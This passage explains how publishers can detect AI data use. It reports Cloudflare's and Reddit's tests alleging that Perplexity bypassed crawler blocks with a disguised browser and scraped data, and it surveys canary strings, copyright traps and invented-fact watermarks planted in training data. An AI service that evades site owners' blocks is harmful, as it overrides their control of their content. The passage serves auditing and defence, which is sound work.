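When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, it also saw requests to the sites from software that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used addresses outside Perplexity's published range. When Cloudflare blocked that software too, Perplexity's answers became less specific and lacked details from the original pages. This is the most convincing part of the test, because blocking a suspected route changed the answers. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

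Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) made two main objections. First, it argued that fetching a page because a user asked about it differs from crawling, which collects pages in advance. Perplexity said it used the fetched pages immediately and neither stored them nor trained on them. Second, it said Cloudflare had wrongly blamed it for 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that runs cloud browsers for other firms. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, at most 1.5 percent of that traffic.

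If the second objection is right, Cloudflare greatly overstated the scale of the disguised visits. But the objection doesn't explain the results from the test sites, since 45,000 requests a day are more than enough to look up a handful of domains. Cloudflare attributed the traffic using machine learning and network signals, and Perplexity complained that Cloudflare had declined to answer questions about its method. Cloudflare also sells tools that block such visits, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about both companies' accounts.

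The first objection fits Cloudflare's test quite well. The questions were about particular domains, so Perplexity could have used them to work out where to look. The test shows that text from a closed site reached an answer, probably through the disguised browser. It doesn't show that Perplexity had read the site before anyone asked, or that it kept the text afterwards. If Perplexity had already read the pages that the vaguer answers were about, the vagueness is some evidence that it hadn't kept them.

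Cloudflare could have tested for a stored copy by taking a page down before asking about it. The firm should likewise revoke the vendor agent's access before asking about the packaging contract, because the agent could otherwise open the file again. The question also mustn't reveal the answer.

### Reddit's test post

The discussion site Reddit set a trap meant to reveal both whether Perplexity was using its content and how Perplexity obtained it. Reddit had told the company in May 2024 to stop using its content without a licence. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in New York that October, describes a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the post's content. Reddit concluded that someone had scraped (automatically copied) the post from Google's results pages. It sued Perplexity and three companies that sell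 scraping services: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy.

The speed practically rules out training, because developers don't retrain a large model within hours of a new post. The text must have come through some kind of search. If the post really was closed to everyone but Google, the text must also have passed through Google.

The trap doesn't show who took the post from there. Reddit itself said that Perplexity "and/or its Co-Defendants" had scraped it. Reddit also had evidence linking Perplexity to SerpApi, whose website listed Perplexity as a customer. According to data Reddit subpoenaed from Google, SerpApi made more than 1.8 billion automated visits to results pages containing Reddit material in the first 13 days of July 2025. These facts make it plausible that Perplexity got the post through SerpApi, but neither concerns the test post itself.

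The conclusion also assumes that no other program read the post directly by faking the name of Google's crawler.

Perplexity replied publicly that it summarises Reddit discussions, links to the threads and doesn't train AI models on content, according to IPWatchdog's *Reddit Dubs Perplexity AI and Data Scraping Companies ‘Would-Be Bank Robbers’* (2025). In its *Motion to Dismiss the First Amended Complaint* (2026), Perplexity described the test post as a single instance and argued that, even if Reddit was right about the route, the post would show only that Perplexity had used results another company had taken from Google. That is a fair description of what the test post can prove on its own.

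Reddit could have learned more by publishing several posts, for example 20 that only Google could crawl, 20 that only Microsoft's Bing could crawl, and 20 closed to every crawler. If Perplexity's answers contained text from only the Google posts, the evidence that the text came through Google would be much stronger. Text from the closed posts would mean that Reddit's barrier had failed or that the posts had leaked from inside Reddit. To identify the scraper, Google would have had to show each suspected company a slightly different version of the text, much as Moore gave each provider its own secrets.

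The case is still open. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July that Judge Paul Engelmayer had refused to dismiss the main claims. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Reddit can still argue that the defendants illegally bypassed Google's bot detection, that SerpApi sold a tool for doing so, and that the defendants conspired. The judge dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, and a second claim about SerpApi's tool. He found it plausible that Perplexity had run the queries itself. But at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't settle what the test post proves.

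ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, reports that the case is going ahead without AWMProxy, which Reddit couldn't locate. Perplexity has since raised a free-speech defence.

### Measuring what a model remembers

If somebody trains a model on the packaging contract, the model may be able to reproduce parts of it without searching for anything. Training adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the text it processes. Researchers can measure the effect by calculating how surprising a text is to the model:

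surprise = −log₂ P(text)

Surprise is measured in bits. A text that the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits, and a text it has memorised has a surprise close to zero. A low score alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because a common sentence such as "The supplier shall deliver all goods on time" would also score low with any model trained on other contracts.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues dealt with this problem in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) by planting random text. They put sentences such as "The random number is", followed by nine random digits, into the training data of models they could test. They then compared the planted number with the other numbers that could have filled the same space. Their measure, exposure, is

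exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

where rank 1 is the least surprising string. With a billion possible numbers, a planted number in first place has an exposure of about 30 bits. One that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1 bit, which is no sign of memory.

Carlini and colleagues wanted to help developers check their own models for leaks. Later researchers adapted the method so that people who publish text could check other companies' models. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues inserted invented sentences into books that were then included in the training data of a new model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia studied marking documents by adding random strings or by replacing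 ordinary letters with look-alikes, a technique some passive marks also use.

Wei, Wang and Jia also found a natural experiment in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its training data contained hashes, which look like random strings, and some of these appeared many times.

| Work | Model | Times the text appeared in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | A small translation model | 4 | The model fully memorised the text |
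| Carlini and colleagues | Smart Compose, which suggests wording in Gmail | 10,000 | Exposure of about 10 bits |
| Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters | 100 | No reliable detection |
| Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters | 1,000, with traps of roughly 75 words | AUC of 0.75 |
| Wei, Wang and Jia | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | At least 90 | Robust detection of hashes |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a trap that was in the training data than to one that wasn't. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. A method with an AUC of 0.75 ranks one pair in four in the wrong order, so it is useful for studying many books but gives weak evidence about any single one.

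The number of repetitions isn't the only thing that matters, since 90 were enough in BLOOM and 100 were not enough in the smaller model. BLOOM is more than 100 times larger and was trained on roughly an eighth as much text. In their own tests, Wei, Wang and Jia likewise found that more training data weakened a mark, but that the mark stayed strong if the model grew too.

*Hubble* (2025), by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, tested the effect of the amount of training data more directly. The team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion word pieces, and inserted the same kinds of text into both collections. A password that appeared once in the smaller collection left a stronger trace than the same password in the larger one. A single copy of the packaging contract would therefore be much easier to detect in a small model that the vendor had trained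 on its clients' files than in a leading commercial model whose training data included the contract.

### The rank test, and why the choice must be random

Suppose the firm generates 1,000 random strings of the same form, such as 12 random words labelled as a reference phrase in an annex. It picks one at random, puts it in the contracts it gives to the vendor, and keeps the other 999 secret. A year later, it ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability that the vendor's model assigns to each.

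If the model has never processed the published string, nothing connects the model with the firm's draw. Some string has to come first, perhaps because its words happen to go well together. But the firm was equally likely to have published any of the 1,000, so the chance that it published that one is 1 in 1,000. In general,

P(rank k or better, if the model never processed the string) = k / 1,000

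A rank of 7 or better would happen by chance 0.7 percent of the time, but a rank of 400 or better would happen 40 percent of the time, so it is not evidence that the model memorized the string. The test can also work when the model has memorized the string too weakly to repeat it. In Smart Compose, an exposure of about 10 bits put the planted text in roughly the top thousandth of the possibilities, but a user would have had almost no chance of getting the product to suggest it.

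The 1 in 1,000 is not the probability that the vendor is innocent. Imagine 100 vendors, 30 of which train models on their clients' contracts, and suppose the test can detect half of those. It would correctly identify 15 vendors and, on average, wrongly identify 0.07 of the 70 others. A vendor whose model ranked the string first would therefore have trained on it with a probability of more than 99 percent. The result gets weaker if the firm tests many models and reports only the best one. With 100 models that never processed the string, the chance of at least one first place is about

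1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 percent. A firm that plans to test 100 models should generate 100,000 strings instead of 1,000. It should also deposit the full list and the result of the draw with a third party before it shares the contracts. Otherwise the vendor could object that the firm looked at the scores first and then decided which string to call the published one.

Without a random draw, the firm would have to use an ordinary membership test, which infers from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that, to convince a third party, the accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag a model that had not trained on the text. That requires knowing how such a model would score the text, and nobody outside the developer can train a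 second copy of a commercial model with one contract left out.

Researchers have often used substitutes for comparison, such as texts written after the model's training ended. But the model might predict the firm's 2024 contracts better than its 2026 contracts only because the newer ones mention tariffs or product names introduced after its training. The firm could then wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the 2024 contracts. The 999 random strings that the firm held back are a fair comparison because only the draw distinguishes them from the published one.

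Zhang and colleagues also accept getting the model to reproduce a long passage as proof. If a short question made the model recite a 60-word clause exactly, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The firm would still have to rule out the packaging supplier as the source, but a random string that only the vendor received avoids this problem.

### Rewording and invented facts

Newer methods are designed to work with fewer repetitions. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi generate several rewordings of each text, publish one and keep the others private. One rewording leaves only a faint trace in a model, but the traces from many passages add up. The method detected four sets of test questions that each appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001 percent of it.

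In a simplified form of this method, the firm writes two versions of each of 1,000 passages and tosses a coin to decide which one to share. If the model has never processed the passages, the shared version should be the less surprising one about 500 times. A count of 560 or more would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The firm could use this method on purchasing guidelines or background notes that it gives the agent, but not on signed contracts, because it couldn't safely reword their clauses.

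*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), by Cui, Wei and colleagues, plants facts about something that doesn't exist, such as a company with a made-up founder, home town and product. These passages look like ordinary text, so a filter that removes strange strings is unlikely to catch them. The owner can check for them by asking the model questions, even if the service returns only text.

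The firm already has suitable material in its decoy contracts. It could draw the invented supplier's home town at random from a list of 1,000 and mention the town in several decoys. A model that had not learned the town in training, and had no search tools or access to the contracts, would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming it at the first attempt. The test can work only if the model has learned the fact, and Cui and colleagues found that models learn invented facts better when the passages are longer, more numerous and contain a greater variety of invented details.

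### When a model's silence means little

The firm's 12 contracts contain 12 copies of its string, far fewer than the 90 in BLOOM or the 1,000 in the copyright-trap experiment. A thousand copies of a 75-word trap would total 75,000 words, 25 times the length of a 3,000-word contract. The firm could instead put one copy in each of 1,000 contracts, but every supplier and employee who used them would have to ignore it.

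Repetition also makes a trap easier to remove. Developers usually deduplicate their training data by deleting repeated text, and a passage that appears 1,000 times is an obvious candidate for deletion. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye tried to avoid this by changing a few words in each copy so that no two were identical. Replacing four word pieces in each copy lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87. But they added the traps while fine-tuning an existing model, a shorter stage of training in which memorized text is easier to detect. A deduplication program that looks for near matches could also still remove the traps.

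The firm may also be unable to run the rank test, because calculating a string's surprise requires the probability that the model gives to each part of the string. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open model such as BLOOM, but many commercial services return only an answer, or probabilities for a few of the words in it. A court or a contract could require the developer to run the test for the firm. Otherwise, the firm can only ask the model about invented facts, and the model may refuse to answer even if it has learned them.

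Text that reaches a developer in September might not affect any product until a new model comes out the following year. The firm has to keep its 999 unpublished strings secret until then, but every test reveals them to the company that runs the model. If that company trains its next model on the test queries, all 1,000 strings will be in its training data. This could hide the effect the firm is looking for, but it wouldn't cause a false accusation, because the queries would give the published string no advantage.

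Most importantly for the firm, a vendor can keep data for years without training a model on it. Storing the packaging contract in a search index, a session transcript or a backup doesn't change the model's parameters, so the rank test can't detect the copy. Questioning the vendor's agent might reveal it, but only if the agent can search where the contract is stored and the vendor lets the firm see an answer that draws on it.
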